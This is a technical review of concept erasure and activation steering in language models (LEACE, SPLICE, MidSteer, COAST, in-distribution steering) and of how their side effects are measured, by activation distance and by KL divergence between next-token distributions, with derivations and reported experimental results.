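# Measuring the side effects of representation edits by changes in a language model's output

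## Representation edits and the damage they can do

A representation edit changes a language model's internal activations while the model runs, without changing its weights. One kind, erasure, aims to make a concept, such as the gender of the person a text describes, unreadable from the activations. Another, steering, aims to make a concept or behaviour, such as the refusal of harmful requests, stronger or weaker in the model's output. Both take far less computation than retraining, but they also tend to have unintended effects. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from earlier work, in which steering a model to be more concise can make it appear less expert. Researchers measure such damage in several ways, and the measures do not always rank two edits in the same order, partly because of where in the model each edit acts.

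### From text to a next-token distribution

These models are transformers. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) divides their operation into five steps. A tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each a number. A lookup table turns each number into a vector, which is combined with information about the token's position. A stack of layers transforms these vectors. A prediction head turns the final vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Then a sampling rule picks one token, the model appends it to the text, and the process repeats.

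Edits act on the stack of layers. A layer does not overwrite its input; it adds to it. In the notation of Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, the vector for one token after layer ℓ is

h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + (attention update) + (feed-forward update).

The attention update brings in information from other tokens, while the feed-forward update depends on this token's vector alone. The running sum goes by the name of the residual stream, and h_ℓ is the activation at layer ℓ: a list of 4,096 numbers in Llama 2-7B-Chat, the model Braun studied. After the last layer, L, the model computes

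p(next token) = softmax(W_U · LN(h_L)).

LN is layer normalization, which rescales the vector. The unembedding matrix W_U has one row per vocabulary token, so the product contains one score per token. Softmax turns these scores into probabilities, which are positive and sum to one. Multiplying the probabilities of a text's successive tokens gives the model's probability for the whole text, as *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) sets out.

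To make an edit, one picks a layer, replaces h_ℓ with some function f(h_ℓ), and lets the remaining layers run as usual. Ong and colleagues do this near the middle of Gemma-3-4B (layer 16 of 34), at every token of both prompt and answer. In one experiment in *Representation Surgery*, Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024) change only the last hidden vector before the prediction. The choice of layer matters because every layer above the edit receives the altered vector without being retrained to handle it. When Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) erased a concept at every layer of a model in *LEACE*, they fitted the erasers in sequence, from the bottom layer up. Erasers fitted separately to each layer of the unedited model may fail when used together, since each one changes the activations that reach the next.

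### Probes and affine edits

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a label from a model's activations, without changing the model. For an activation h, a linear probe computes Wh + c, which gives each class a weighted sum of h's coordinates plus a constant. If the probe does well on texts it has not seen, the label is linearly readable at that layer, but this does not show that the model uses the label. Belrose and colleagues note that probes for part of speech do best on the earlier layers of BERT (an older model that fills in masked words), but erasing part of speech hurt BERT's word predictions most at layer 11.

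Linear probes work often enough that many researchers treat features as directions in activation space. Braun considers the strong version of this idea, that all or nearly all features are directions, almost certainly false for transformers, but grants that some features are approximately directions. That is enough to make simple edits worth trying. The usual ones are affine, meaning they have the form f(h) = Ah + b for some matrix A and vector b, and most of them are of four kinds.

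Adding a vector is the simplest:

f(h) = h + αv.

The vector v is usually the mean activation on texts that show a behaviour minus the mean on texts that do not. The number α sets the edit's strength, and a negative α suppresses the behaviour.

Projecting out a direction removes whatever part of the activation lies along v:

f(h) = h − ⟨h, v⟩v, with v of length one.

Here ⟨h, v⟩ is the inner product. The requirement that v have length one is easy to forget, but if v has length two, the formula subtracts four times the component it should. Subtracting exactly twice the component gives the mirror image of h. In *MidSteer*, Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026) describe this reflection as a way to swap a concept for its opposite.

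Mean matching needs two classes of input, a source class with mean activation μ₀ and a target class with mean μ₁:

f(h) = h + (μ₁ − μ₀) if the input belongs to the source class, and f(h) = h otherwise.

This is like adding a vector with α = 1, except that only the source class moves. The edit therefore requires knowing or predicting which class an input belongs to. For gender, Singh and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict the class, with 96.8% accuracy on held-out data. For toxicity, they checked which of the two class means was closer to the activation.

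Mean-and-covariance matching also gives the source class the spread of the target class. Singh and colleagues call their version MiMiC, for "minimally modified counterfactuals". With Σ₀ and Σ₁ for the covariance matrices of the two classes (both of full rank), it sends a source activation to

f(h) = μ₁ + A(h − μ₀), where A = Σ₀^(−1/2) (Σ₀^(1/2) Σ₁ Σ₀^(1/2))^(1/2) Σ₀^(−1/2),

and again leaves the target class alone. In one dimension the matrix A shrinks to σ₁/σ₀, the ratio of the standard deviations, and the recipe becomes familiar: subtract the old mean, stretch, add the new mean. It is also the map that carries one Gaussian distribution onto another with the least average squared movement.

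### When is a concept erased?

*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) called a set of vectors linearly guarded for an attribute when no linear classifier predicts the attribute better than guessing the majority class. Belrose and colleagues restated this in terms of expected loss and found that a constant guess does as well as any linear classifier if and only if every class has the same mean activation.

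Half of the proof takes a few lines. Take any linear probe Wh + c and any loss that is convex in the probe's output, such as cross-entropy. Jensen's inequality holds that the average of a convex function is at least the function of the average. Within class z, whose mean activation is μ_z, this gives

average loss over class z ≥ loss at the output Wμ_z + c.

Now suppose all the class means equal one common mean μ. Then the right-hand side is the loss of a probe that outputs the constant Wμ + c for every input. So no linear probe can beat the best constant guess.

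For the other half, consider the best constant guess under cross-entropy, which gives each class i its base rate p_i. At that guess, the gradient of the expected loss with respect to the probe's weights for class i is p_i(μ − μ_i), where μ_i is the class mean and μ is the overall mean. If any class mean differs from μ, the gradient is nonzero, and a small step against it gives a linear probe with lower expected loss than the constant guess.

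The guarantee depends on the loss being convex, and plain accuracy is not a convex loss. Suppose class A sits at −1 nine times in ten and at +9 otherwise, while class B sits at +1 nine times in ten and at −9 otherwise. Both means are zero, yet a threshold at zero sorts 90% of cases correctly. Training with cross-entropy would not find that threshold, since the constant guess is already optimal. The guarantee also covers only linear probes. After Ravfogel and colleagues erased gender from a set of word vectors, a linear classifier's accuracy fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network still recovered gender 85.0% of the time. Finally, the guarantee applies to the dataset as a whole, so gender can be impossible for a linear probe to predict across all biographies but still predictable among those of nurses.

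The theorem makes it easy to tell which edits erase. Adding the same vector to every activation shifts all the class means equally, so the differences between them remain and a newly trained probe does as well as before. Projecting out v removes the difference between two means only if v is parallel to that difference. Mean matching removes it by shifting one class so that its mean equals the other's, which makes it both a linear erasure and a form of steering.

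The model's behavior after the edit can still vary a good deal. In an example from Singh and colleagues, a model whose activations no longer separate toxic from harmless text might lose the ability to tell them apart, and could even produce more toxic text. To get harmless output, the edit has to move the activations to the harmless side, because merging the two sides is not enough.

### Choosing what to remove

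Erasure methods differ mainly in how they pick the directions to remove. Ravfogel and colleagues' iterative nullspace projection (INLP) trains a linear classifier for the attribute, projects the activations onto the directions the classifier does not use, trains a new classifier on what is left, and repeats until no linear classifier can predict the attribute. The equal-means theorem shows why this can take many rounds. A classifier's weight vector need not point along the gap between the means, so part of the gap can survive each projection. The word-vector experiment ran for 35 rounds. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) removed the gap itself with a single projection. This protected about as well as INLP against linear classifiers and disturbed the nearest neighbours of randomly chosen words less.

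*Gold Doesn't Always Glitter* (Shao, Ziser and Cohen, 2022) introduces spectral attribute removal (SAL), which computes the covariance between activations and labels and removes the directions along which activations vary most with the label. For an attribute with two values, SAL is equivalent to the single projection along the gap.

LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, first whitens the activations, which means rescaling them so that they have equal variance in all directions and no correlations. It then projects out the directions that covary with the label and undoes the whitening:

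f(h) = h − S⁺PS(h − μ),

where S is the whitening matrix, S⁺ its pseudoinverse and P the orthogonal projection onto those directions. Among affine edits that guard the concept, it moves the activations least in mean square. Gaintseva and colleagues proved that plain projection along the mean difference is a special case of LEACE, the case in which the activations have zero mean and are already white. Real activations are not like that, so in practice the two edits come apart.

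Erasure methods can differ greatly in how many dimensions they remove. When Belrose and colleagues erased 18 part-of-speech tags from BERT, 20 rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions from the embedding, and a classifier could still predict the tags better than always guessing the most common one. LEACE removed only 17 dimensions. The additional 343 that INLP removed probably held some useful information.

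### On-target effect and collateral damage

A standard test case is a collection of short biographies from the web, each labeled with the person's gender and one of 28 professions. Suppose an employer wants software that sorts biographies by profession without regard to gender. The edit's intended, or on-target, effect is to make gender unreadable. Profession should remain as readable as before, and any loss there is collateral damage, also called a side effect or an off-target effect. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, write that erasure should ideally remove the sensitive attribute and nothing else.

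The gender and profession labels are not independent. Some professions in the data are mostly female and others mostly male, so a profession classifier can get some of its accuracy from gender, and erasing gender should remove that accuracy. When profession accuracy falls by two points, as it did for LEACE on BERT, some of the fall may be what the employer asked for. Simai and colleagues assume for their guarantees that the attribute is independent of everything else, which they acknowledge is idealized. Where that assumption fails, an edit cannot both erase the attribute perfectly and preserve everything else perfectly. The line between on-target effect and collateral damage therefore depends partly on what the person making the edit wanted, so measurement alone cannot fully separate the two.

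Even with the goal fixed, damage has more than one possible source, and Braun offers two hypotheses for steering. The edit may push activations outside the range that later layers received in training, which would make the output worse in general. Or the steering direction may overlap with the directions of other features, which would shift particular unrelated traits. Larger edits make both more likely, and an edit that barely affects its target will usually look harmless, so a fair comparison of two edits holds the on-target effect equal.

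Definitions of the damage also differ in whether they refer to the activations or the output. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the expected squared change in the activations along feature directions other than the target. This is narrower than the definition used here, which covers any unintended change the edit produces, especially in behaviour. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (2026) splits the next-token distribution into a part that carries the concept and a part that carries everything else, and aims to change the second part as little as possible when steering. *FishBack* (2026) similarly sets aside the tokens that express the concept and compares the probabilities of the remaining tokens before and after the edit.

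Ong and colleagues steered three models towards one whole behaviour at a time and had another model score the answers on 67 behaviours, separating the effect on the steered behaviour from the effects on the others. Between 33% and 50% of the pairs of steered and unsteered behaviours showed a statistically significant side effect, or roughly 22 to 33 side effects for each behaviour steered. Since side effects are normal, the practical question is how much damage an edit does and what kind.

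Four measures address the model's behaviour or what remains readable in it:

- KL divergence measures how far the edited model's next-token distribution departs from the original's on the same text.
- Perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, rises when the edited model predicts a text less well.
- Probes for other attributes test whether labels such as profession remain readable from the edited activations.
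- Task scores record how well the edited model answers test questions, or how a judge rates what it writes.

Edit distance is how far the edit moves the activations under a stated norm, for example the average of ‖f(h) − h‖². Computing it does not require running any layers above the edit.

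## Distance in activation space

Judging an edit by how far it moves the activations takes the least compute, and several methods for erasure and steering minimise this distance directly. The activations carry much more than the concept being edited, and nobody can list all of it, but an edit that barely moves them should presumably leave most of the rest unchanged. *LEACE* explicitly gives this assumption as its reason for keeping the edit "small". It measures size by a mean squared norm, which it describes as "a local quadratic approximation to any measure of divergence", with KL divergence as the example.

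That remark depends on two conditions. The change must be small for a quadratic approximation to be accurate, but an eraser has to make the class means equal, however far apart they start. The approximation also needs the right norm, which for a model's output generally differs from one input to the next.

### Deriving the eraser

Let M be a symmetric matrix with no negative eigenvalues. It defines an inner product, under which a change Δ in the activation has squared length ΔᵀMΔ, written ‖Δ‖²_M. With M equal to the identity matrix this is ordinary Euclidean length. LEACE looks for the affine edit f(h) = Ah + b that solves

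minimise E‖Ah + b − h‖²_M subject to Cov(Ah + b, z) = 0.

Here z is the label, written as a vector with a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. The constraint is equivalent to the equal-means condition. A coordinate's covariance with the indicator of class j is the base rate of class j times the difference between the coordinate's mean in that class and its overall mean, so the covariances are all zero exactly when the class means are equal.

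The constant b doesn't affect a covariance, so the constraint reduces to AΣ_hz = 0, where Σ_hz holds the covariances between h and z. This determines which directions A must send to zero, but not what A does to the others. Earlier methods used orthogonal projections because they take a point to the nearest point of a given subspace. But the edited activations don't have to lie in the subspace perpendicular to the erased directions, and LEACE moves the activations less on average by letting them lie elsewhere.

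The solution is the whiten, project, unwhiten formula given earlier, f(h) = h − S⁺PS(h − μ), where μ is the mean of the activations, Σ is their covariance matrix, and S = Σ^(−1/2). If some directions have no variance, a pseudoinverse replaces the inverse. P projects onto the span of SΣ_hz, which contains every whitened direction that covaries with the label. Perpendicular directions are uncorrelated in whitened coordinates, so the part that remains can't linearly predict the part that was removed. The matrix M does not appear in the formula, so the same eraser is optimal for every fixed inner product.

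The proof works one coordinate at a time. Choose perpendicular axes along which M is diagonal, with weights m₁, m₂ and so on. The objective becomes a sum,

m₁E[(f(h)₁ − h₁)²] + m₂E[(f(h)₂ − h₂)²] + …,

and the constraint splits in the same way, since each edited coordinate has to be uncorrelated with the label and no condition links one coordinate to another. Each term depends on its own row of A and its own entry of b. A positive weight mᵢ makes a term larger or smaller without moving its minimum, so the weights are irrelevant.

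This leaves a least-squares problem for each coordinate, which is to find the linear function of the activation that is closest to hᵢ and uncorrelated with the label. We can write hᵢ − μᵢ as a weighted sum of whitened coordinates, with axes chosen so that the first few span the directions that covary with the label. To be uncorrelated with the label, the function must have zero weight on those few. Changing any other weight by ε adds ε² to the error, so the other weights should stay the same. This is the whiten, project, unwhiten procedure, and it gives the same map whichever axes one starts from.

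The theorem also covers matrices of the form M = qqᵀ, for which the squared length of Δ is (q·Δ)². So if a later part of the model computes a fixed weighted sum q·h of the activation h, no affine eraser changes that sum less in mean square than LEACE does, and this holds for every q at once. However, the result concerns averages, and real layers are not fixed weighted sums.

### An example with two coordinates

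Suppose each input is a pair (x₁, x₂) of values ±1, each value equally likely, and the two signs agree 80% of the time. The concept Z has probability

P(Z = 1 | x) = 0.5 + 0.25x₁ − 0.15x₂.

The average of x₁x₂ is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The covariances with the concept are therefore

Cov(x₁, Z) = 0.25 − 0.15 × 0.6 = 0.16,

Cov(x₂, Z) = 0.25 × 0.6 − 0.15 = 0.

Only x₁ covaries with the concept, because the direct effect of x₂ exactly cancels the association x₂ gets from its positive correlation with x₁. An orthogonal projection erases the concept by setting x₁ to 0. LEACE replaces x₁ with its best linear prediction from x₂, which is 0.6x₂.

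| Input | Share of inputs | P(Z = 1) | After orthogonal projection | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 40% | 0.6 | (0, 1) | (0.6, 1) |
| (1, −1) | 10% | 0.9 | (0, −1) | (−0.6, −1) |
| (−1, 1) | 10% | 0.1 | (0, 1) | (0.6, 1) |
| (−1, −1) | 40% | 0.4 | (0, −1) | (−0.6, −1) |

The projection moves every input by 1, so its mean squared distance is 1. LEACE's distance is E[(x₁ − 0.6x₂)²] = 1 − 0.36 = 0.64. *LEACE* has a similar example, in which the second coordinate is the sum of the first and the label. The distances there are 2 for the orthogonal projection and 1 for the oblique one.

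The average doesn't show how unevenly LEACE moves inputs. It moves the 80% with matching signs by only 0.4 and the other 20% by 1.6, which is further than the projection moves any input. If harm grows faster than the square of the distance, that 20% could matter more than the rest.

A much smaller edit is possible if the label is known when the edit runs. *LEACE* also shows that the smallest such edit satisfying the linear criterion shifts each class so that its mean equals the overall mean. In the example, the class means of x₁ are 0.32 and −0.32, so every input moves by 0.32 and the mean squared distance falls to about 0.10. No linear classifier trained with a convex loss can then beat a constant guess. But the edit makes the concept easier for a nonlinear classifier to recover. Before the edit, the best possible classifier was right 66% of the time. Afterwards, x₁ is 0.68 or −1.32 when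 Z = 1, and 1.32 or −0.68 when Z = 0, so a nonlinear classifier could be right every time.

Oblique projections can also lengthen a vector, which orthogonal projections cannot do. In early experiments with erasure at every layer, LEACE made the activations at certain layers of some models grow until the output was no longer a number. SAL, an orthogonal projection, never did this, although it disrupted the models more on average. *LEACE* therefore blends the two projection matrices whenever the oblique one would raise the total variance of the activations, using just enough of the orthogonal one to bring the variance back to its original level. The blend still erases the concept because both matrices send the same directions to zero, and so does any weighted average of them.

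### Does a smaller edit preserve more?

In the two-coordinate example, both erasers leave x₂ intact and destroy whatever information x₁ added to it. They retain the same information, yet their distances are 1 and 0.64. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) proves a general version of this result. If two projections send the same directions to zero, linear classifiers trained on the two sets of edited activations make identical predictions, provided the loss is strictly convex and there is no regularisation. SAL, LEACE and every other projection that removes only the directions covarying with the label therefore lead to the same predictions, however far each one moves the activations.

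So the smaller distance can help only a reader of the activations that does not adapt fully to the edit, such as the layers above the edit in a language model, which are not retrained. Holstege and colleagues doubt that the smallest edit is the best one for these layers, because the distance objective ignores the task. Their method, SPLICE, keeps LEACE's constraint and adds a second, that the projection A must leave the covariance between the activations and a chosen task label y unchanged (AΣ_hy = Σ_hy). Among the projections that meet both constraints, SPLICE picks the one with the smallest distance. An extra constraint can never lower a minimum, so SPLICE moves the activations at least as far as LEACE does.

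They tested the three methods on the last layer of Llama models, with prompts about people in various professions. The aim was to remove gender stereotypes, such as that plumbers are men, and keep gender facts, such as that waitresses are women. For each model they estimated how many times the odds of "he" over "she" rise when a profession's stereotype score or factual score rises by one unit. All three methods brought the stereotype multiplier down from between 3.6 and 4.0 to between 0.79 and 0.88, where 1 would mean no effect. That is close to a matched comparison. The factual multipliers differed far more:

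| Model | Unedited | SAL | LEACE | SPLICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 15.71 | 5.90 | 12.14 | 24.27 |
| Llama 2 13B | 20.2 | 4.81 | 16.32 | 33.24 |
| Llama 3 8B | 19.02 | 3.50 | 7.68 | 13.43 |

SAL, which ignores correlations between features, did worst throughout. Whether LEACE or SPLICE did better depends on what counts as damage. If the goal is to keep as much reliance on factual gender as possible, SPLICE, the larger edit, does better in all three models. If any departure from the original model counts as damage, LEACE does better in both Llama 2 models, where SPLICE overshoots the original by more than half, and SPLICE does better only in Llama 3. SPLICE also sometimes fails in middle layers, and Holstege and colleagues have no theory of when preserving the covariance should help.

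### Switching one concept for another

Minimal disturbance can guide steering too. Gaintseva and colleagues apply it to switching, where an edit should turn one concept into another, say horses into motorcycles, and otherwise change as little as possible. Their first version, LEACE-Switch, reverses the concept's covariance where LEACE removes it. The constraint becomes Cov(f(h), z) = −Cov(h, z), and the solution subtracts LEACE's correction twice:

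f(h) = h − 2S⁺PS(h − μ).

This swaps in both directions, so motorcycles also turn into horses. It also presupposes that everything in the data is one or the other.

MidSteer, short for minimal disturbance steering, drops both features. Let c₁ be the covariance of the activation with the presence of the source concept, and c₂ its covariance with the presence of the target. MidSteer requires the edited activation to covary with the source concept as the original did with the target, and finds the affine edit with the least mean squared distance that achieves this. For a single pair of concepts and an invertible Σ, the solution simplifies to

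f(h) = h + s(h)(c₂ − c₁), where s(h) = c₁ᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ) / (c₁ᵀΣ⁻¹c₁).

The score s(h) measures how strongly the activation expresses the source concept, and the edit moves the activation from source towards target in proportion to s(h). Setting c₂ to zero gives LEACE. Gaintseva and colleagues state the result for Euclidean distance, but the constraint again splits coordinate by coordinate, so the argument used for LEACE also shows that MidSteer is optimal for every fixed inner product.

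One-way and two-way switching gave clearly different results in SDXL, an image generator. All three methods turned horses into motorcycles about equally well. When prompts already asked for a motorcycle, the score for how well the image matched "motorcycle" stayed at 70.7 under MidSteer but fell to 53.3 under LEACE-Switch and 52.9 under plain reflection, which skips whitening.

Another experiment tried to switch toxicity to helpfulness in Llama-2-7B-chat. At five times the default strength, MidSteer lowered a toxicity score from 0.371 to 0.281, left helpfulness at 0.117, and kept the score for four unrelated concepts at 8.48 out of 10, against 8.46 without steering. Plain steering at the same nominal strength left toxicity at 0.380 and cut the unrelated score to 3.11. LEACE-Switch changed the model's answers to general-knowledge questions slightly less than MidSteer did, but it lowered toxicity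 only to 0.346. Because the two methods reduced toxicity by different amounts, this comparison does not show which would have smaller side effects for the same reduction. The theorem also concerns an edit at one layer, while these experiments edited every attention layer.

### Steering one activation at a time

The inner product stops being irrelevant when the target is a condition on each activation. Suppose steering must raise the activation's score along a direction d by a set amount t, so that dᵀΔ = t. The coordinates are now linked, because moving less along one axis means moving more along another, and M sets the rate of exchange. If M is invertible, the cheapest change is

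Δ = t M⁻¹d / (dᵀM⁻¹d).

Three choices of M are common:

- Euclidean distance uses the identity matrix, so every direction costs the same, and the cheapest change is to add a multiple of d.
- Mahalanobis distance uses Σ⁻¹, the inverse of the covariance matrix. It counts steps in standard deviations, so moving along a direction in which activations rarely vary is expensive.
- Second-moment weighting uses C = E[hhᵀ], which equals Σ when the mean is zero. Moving along a direction in which activations are usually large is expensive.

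The last two conflict. For example, suppose two uncorrelated coordinates have mean zero and variances 4 and 0.25, with d = (1, 1) and t = 1.

| Distance | Squared length of a unit step on axis 1 | Squared length of a unit step on axis 2 | Cheapest Δ with Δ₁ + Δ₂ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | 1 | 1 | (0.50, 0.50) |
| Mahalanobis | 0.25 | 4 | (0.94, 0.06) |
| Second-moment | 4 | 0.25 | (0.06, 0.94) |

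Under Mahalanobis distance, a unit step along axis 2 is four times as long as one along axis 1 (sixteen times in squared distance). Second-moment weighting reverses this ratio. Two people using these different measures could therefore each steer with "minimal disturbance", reach the same score along d, and make nearly opposite edits.

The case for Mahalanobis distance depends on the first of Braun's two hypotheses, that steering does harm by pushing activations out of their usual range. A step of length 1 along an axis with standard deviation 0.5 is two standard deviations and could easily leave that range, while the same step along an axis with standard deviation 2 is only half a standard deviation. *Why Steering Works* (2026) builds on the same hypothesis. It assumes that activations concentrate near a low-dimensional surface, and models the loss of capability as a smooth function of how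 far steering moves an activation from that surface.

Vogels, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *In-Distribution Steering*, use the distance to set the steering strength separately for each token. They collect activations from prompts that show the desired behaviour, reduce them to fewer dimensions, and compute the mean μ₊ and covariance Σ₊ of the result. The Mahalanobis distance of a reduced activation x from this group is

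√((x − μ₊)ᵀ Σ₊⁻¹ (x − μ₊)).

The cutoff is the distance within which 95% of the group falls. The method adds the largest multiple α of the steering vector that keeps the activation inside the cutoff. Squaring the distance turns this condition into a quadratic inequality in α, so the answer is the larger root. If no multiple brings the activation inside the cutoff, the method uses the one that brings it closest.

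Mahalanobis distance measures how unusual the activation is after the edit, not how far the edit moved it. An activation that moves from three standard deviations out to the mean has moved far but become more typical. In tests on six models and seven datasets, the method, which uses this distance to adapt the edit's strength to the input, had an average rank of 1.67 among four for steering success, while the better of two fixed strengths had 2.52. This is some evidence for adapting the strength, but only weak evidence for using Mahalanobis distance in particular, since a method could also adapt the strength using a different distance.

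### Second-moment weighting and COAST

Nguyen and colleagues argue for the opposite weighting. Their measure of collateral damage, the expected squared change along non-target feature directions f, is

E[(f·Δ)²] = ΔᵀE[ffᵀ]Δ.

Nobody has a complete list of a model's features. One could learn a dictionary of them and weight each by how strongly it tends to be active, but that takes extra training for every layer and ignores which features are active together. If an activation is a weighted sum of features, its second-moment matrix C already contains both the individual strengths and the joint activity, so Nguyen and colleagues use C as the weight. They reason that directions with a lot of activity carry features the model uses a lot, so changes along them should count for more.

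This argument and the one for Mahalanobis distance are both plausible, but neither accounts for the layers above the edit. Later layers might ignore or amplify a direction in which activations vary little, and we can't determine which from the statistics of the activations.

Their method is called COAST, for collateral-damage minimizing activation steering. It scales the activation h to length one and looks for the new activation x that solves

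minimise (x − h)ᵀC(x − h) subject to ‖x‖ = 1 and d·x = α,

where d also has length one and α is the required alignment with it. Afterwards it restores the original length. The two constraints confine x to something like a circle of latitude on a globe with d at the pole. COAST starts at the point on that circle nearest to h in Euclidean distance, then moves along the circle to reduce the weighted cost. In practice a single step was enough. Nguyen and colleagues estimated C from 100,000 token activations on ordinary web text, scaled in the same way. If C were a multiple of the identity, the starting point would already be optimal, and COAST would reduce to Slerp, which rotates h straight towards d.

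To check that the weighted distance tracks real harm, they steered Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and plotted its accuracy on six benchmarks against (x − h)ᵀC(x − h), averaged over layers and activations. The benchmarks were 100-question versions of well-known tests, whose subjects included school science, mathematics and common sense. The correlation was below −0.9 on every benchmark, and they conclude that the distance reliably predicts the decline in performance.

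The points in those plots come from two methods, COAST and ActAdd (plain vector addition), each run at many strengths, with ActAdd's coefficient ranging from −10 to 10. Stronger steering moves activations further and lowers accuracy, so almost any measure that grows with strength would have a strong negative correlation with accuracy. ActAdd changes the activation by λd, and the squared length of λd is λ² times a constant under every fixed M. Across ActAdd's points, squared Euclidean or Mahalanobis distance would therefore correlate with accuracy exactly as well as the weighted distance does. The result supports the claim that larger edits do more harm, but it gives little reason to prefer one weighting over another.

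A better test would hold the steering effect fixed and check which distance better identifies the less harmful edit. The comparison between COAST and Slerp comes closest, since the two share the same constraints and differ only in the weighting. Averaged over the same range of strengths, their accuracies were within 0.33 percentage points of each other in all four models tested, with each method ahead in two. COAST made the models comply with harmful requests more often in three of the four, by at most 2.1 points. COAST's accuracy advantage over ActAdd reached 20% at equal steering success, but much of that advantage may come from keeping the activation's length fixed, which Slerp also does.

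## KL divergence between next-token distributions

Edit distance ignores the layers above the edit. The most direct way to take them into account is to run them, and then compare the model's predictions with and without the edit. KL divergence, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, turns that comparison into a number. If p is the original model's distribution over the next token and q is the edited model's, then

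KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y) log( p(y) / q(y) ),

where the sum runs over every token y in the vocabulary. In words, it is the average log ratio of the two probabilities over tokens drawn from the original model. It is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Natural logarithms give an answer in nats and base-2 logarithms give one in bits, with one nat equal to about 1.44 bits.

### What each direction punishes

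Swapping p and q changes the KL divergence. Suppose an edit raises the probability of a nonsense token from 0.01% to 10% and shrinks every other probability in proportion. KL(original ‖ edited) is then 0.105 nats, while KL(edited ‖ original) is 0.596 nats.

The first figure, the forward KL, is low because it weights each token by its original probability, and the original model almost never produced the nonsense token. It mostly reflects the other tokens becoming a tenth less likely. If the nonsense token had been a million times rarer in the original model, the forward KL would still be 0.105, but the reverse KL would rise to about 2 because it weights tokens by the edited model's probabilities.

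The opposite edit, which cuts a token's probability from 10% to 0.01%, swaps the two values, so forward KL is now the larger one. Forward KL therefore mainly penalizes lowering the probability of tokens that were likely under the original model, while reverse KL mainly penalizes raising the probability of tokens that were unlikely. Either change could be the damage that matters, and both values come from the same pair of distributions at any one position, so there is little reason not to compute both.

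KL is also infinite if q gives zero probability to a token that p allows. Softmax never outputs an exact zero, but people often save memory by keeping only the most likely tokens, which leaves the rest at zero. For this reason among others, *Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, 2026), a study of how fine-tuning changes next-token distributions, uses Jensen–Shannon divergence instead. This is the average of each distribution's KL from the midpoint between them. It is symmetric and never exceeds log 2, or 0.693 nats. The cap stops a few extreme positions from dominating an average, but it can also give a bad position and a catastrophic one nearly the same score.

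### From one token to a whole text

The usual procedure takes two forward passes over the same tokens, one with the original model and one with the edit in place, and records the predicted next-token distribution at every position. It then computes the KL divergence between the two distributions at each position and averages over positions. Because the model generates no text, the only randomness comes from the choice of input text.

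There is a case in which this average has a precise meaning for whole texts. Since a text's probability is a product over its tokens, the log ratio between two models is a sum with one term per token. Averaging each term over the possible next tokens gives the KL at that position. Therefore

KL(P ‖ Q) = E[ Σ_t KL( p(· | x_<t) ‖ q(· | x_<t) ) ],

where P and Q are the two models' distributions over whole texts, x_<t is the text before position t, and the expectation is over texts x drawn from P. *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (2025) derives this for texts of a fixed length.

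One could also estimate the left-hand side by sampling texts from the original model and averaging their log ratios. That estimate is correct on average but noisy, and it can be negative even though KL never is. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, replace each token's log ratio with the exact KL at its position. They prove that the new estimate is also correct on average and never has higher variance than the first.

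The identity holds only if the original model wrote the text. Most evaluations of edits use web pages instead, so the average describes how predictions changed on those pages and does not estimate the KL between the two models' outputs. Estimating the reverse KL between whole texts requires text that the edited model wrote.

### Early uses

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) were among the first to compute the KL divergence between a model's word predictions before and after an erasure. To find out which linguistic properties BERT relies on when it predicts words, they removed each property from the last layer with INLP and measured how much the predictions changed. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions as INLP had removed.

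| Property removed | Directions removed | KL after erasure | KL after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels | 738 | 8.53 | 8.11 |
| Fine-grained part of speech | 585 | 7.63 | 4.61 |
| Coarse part of speech | 264 | 3.21 | 0.36 |
| Named entities | 133 | 1.24 | 0.08 |
| Phrase starts | 36 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The random-removal control matters a great deal when interpreting KL. Erasing coarse part of speech and named entities moved BERT's predictions roughly nine and fifteen times as far, respectively, as random removal did, which is good evidence that BERT uses those properties. Elazar and colleagues draw the same conclusion about dependency labels (the grammatical role each word plays), but the KL figures hardly support it. Erasing those labels removed 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations, and removing any 738 ruins the predictions. When the researchers repeated the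 experiment with the input words masked, the KL was 7.77 for both erasure and random removal.

In that study, a large KL was a useful result because it showed that the model's predictions depended on the property. Later work on steering treated it as an unwanted side effect. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, steered LLaMA-7B towards true answers by shifting the outputs of selected attention heads. They tested the method on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that tend to elicit common misconceptions, and tracked the KL of next-token predictions on a sample of web text to help choose the steering strength. In one comparison, steering raised the share of true answers from 31.6% to 49.1%, with a KL of 0.40. It also made Alpaca and Vicuna, two chat models built on LLaMA, more truthful, with KLs of 0.61 and 1.41 respectively.

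They too ran a control with random directions. At a nominal strength of 20, steering along random directions gave a KL of 0.02 and barely changed truthfulness, while steering along the difference between the mean activations for true and false answers gave a KL of 0.27. The larger change in predictions therefore depended on the direction of the edit, not merely on the activations being disturbed.

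A follow-up, *Non-Linear Inference Time Intervention* (2024), plots accuracy on TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions against KL on web text for many settings of each method. The newer method is more accurate at every value of KL. This is a matched comparison in reverse, since it holds the side effect (KL) equal and compares the benefit (accuracy).

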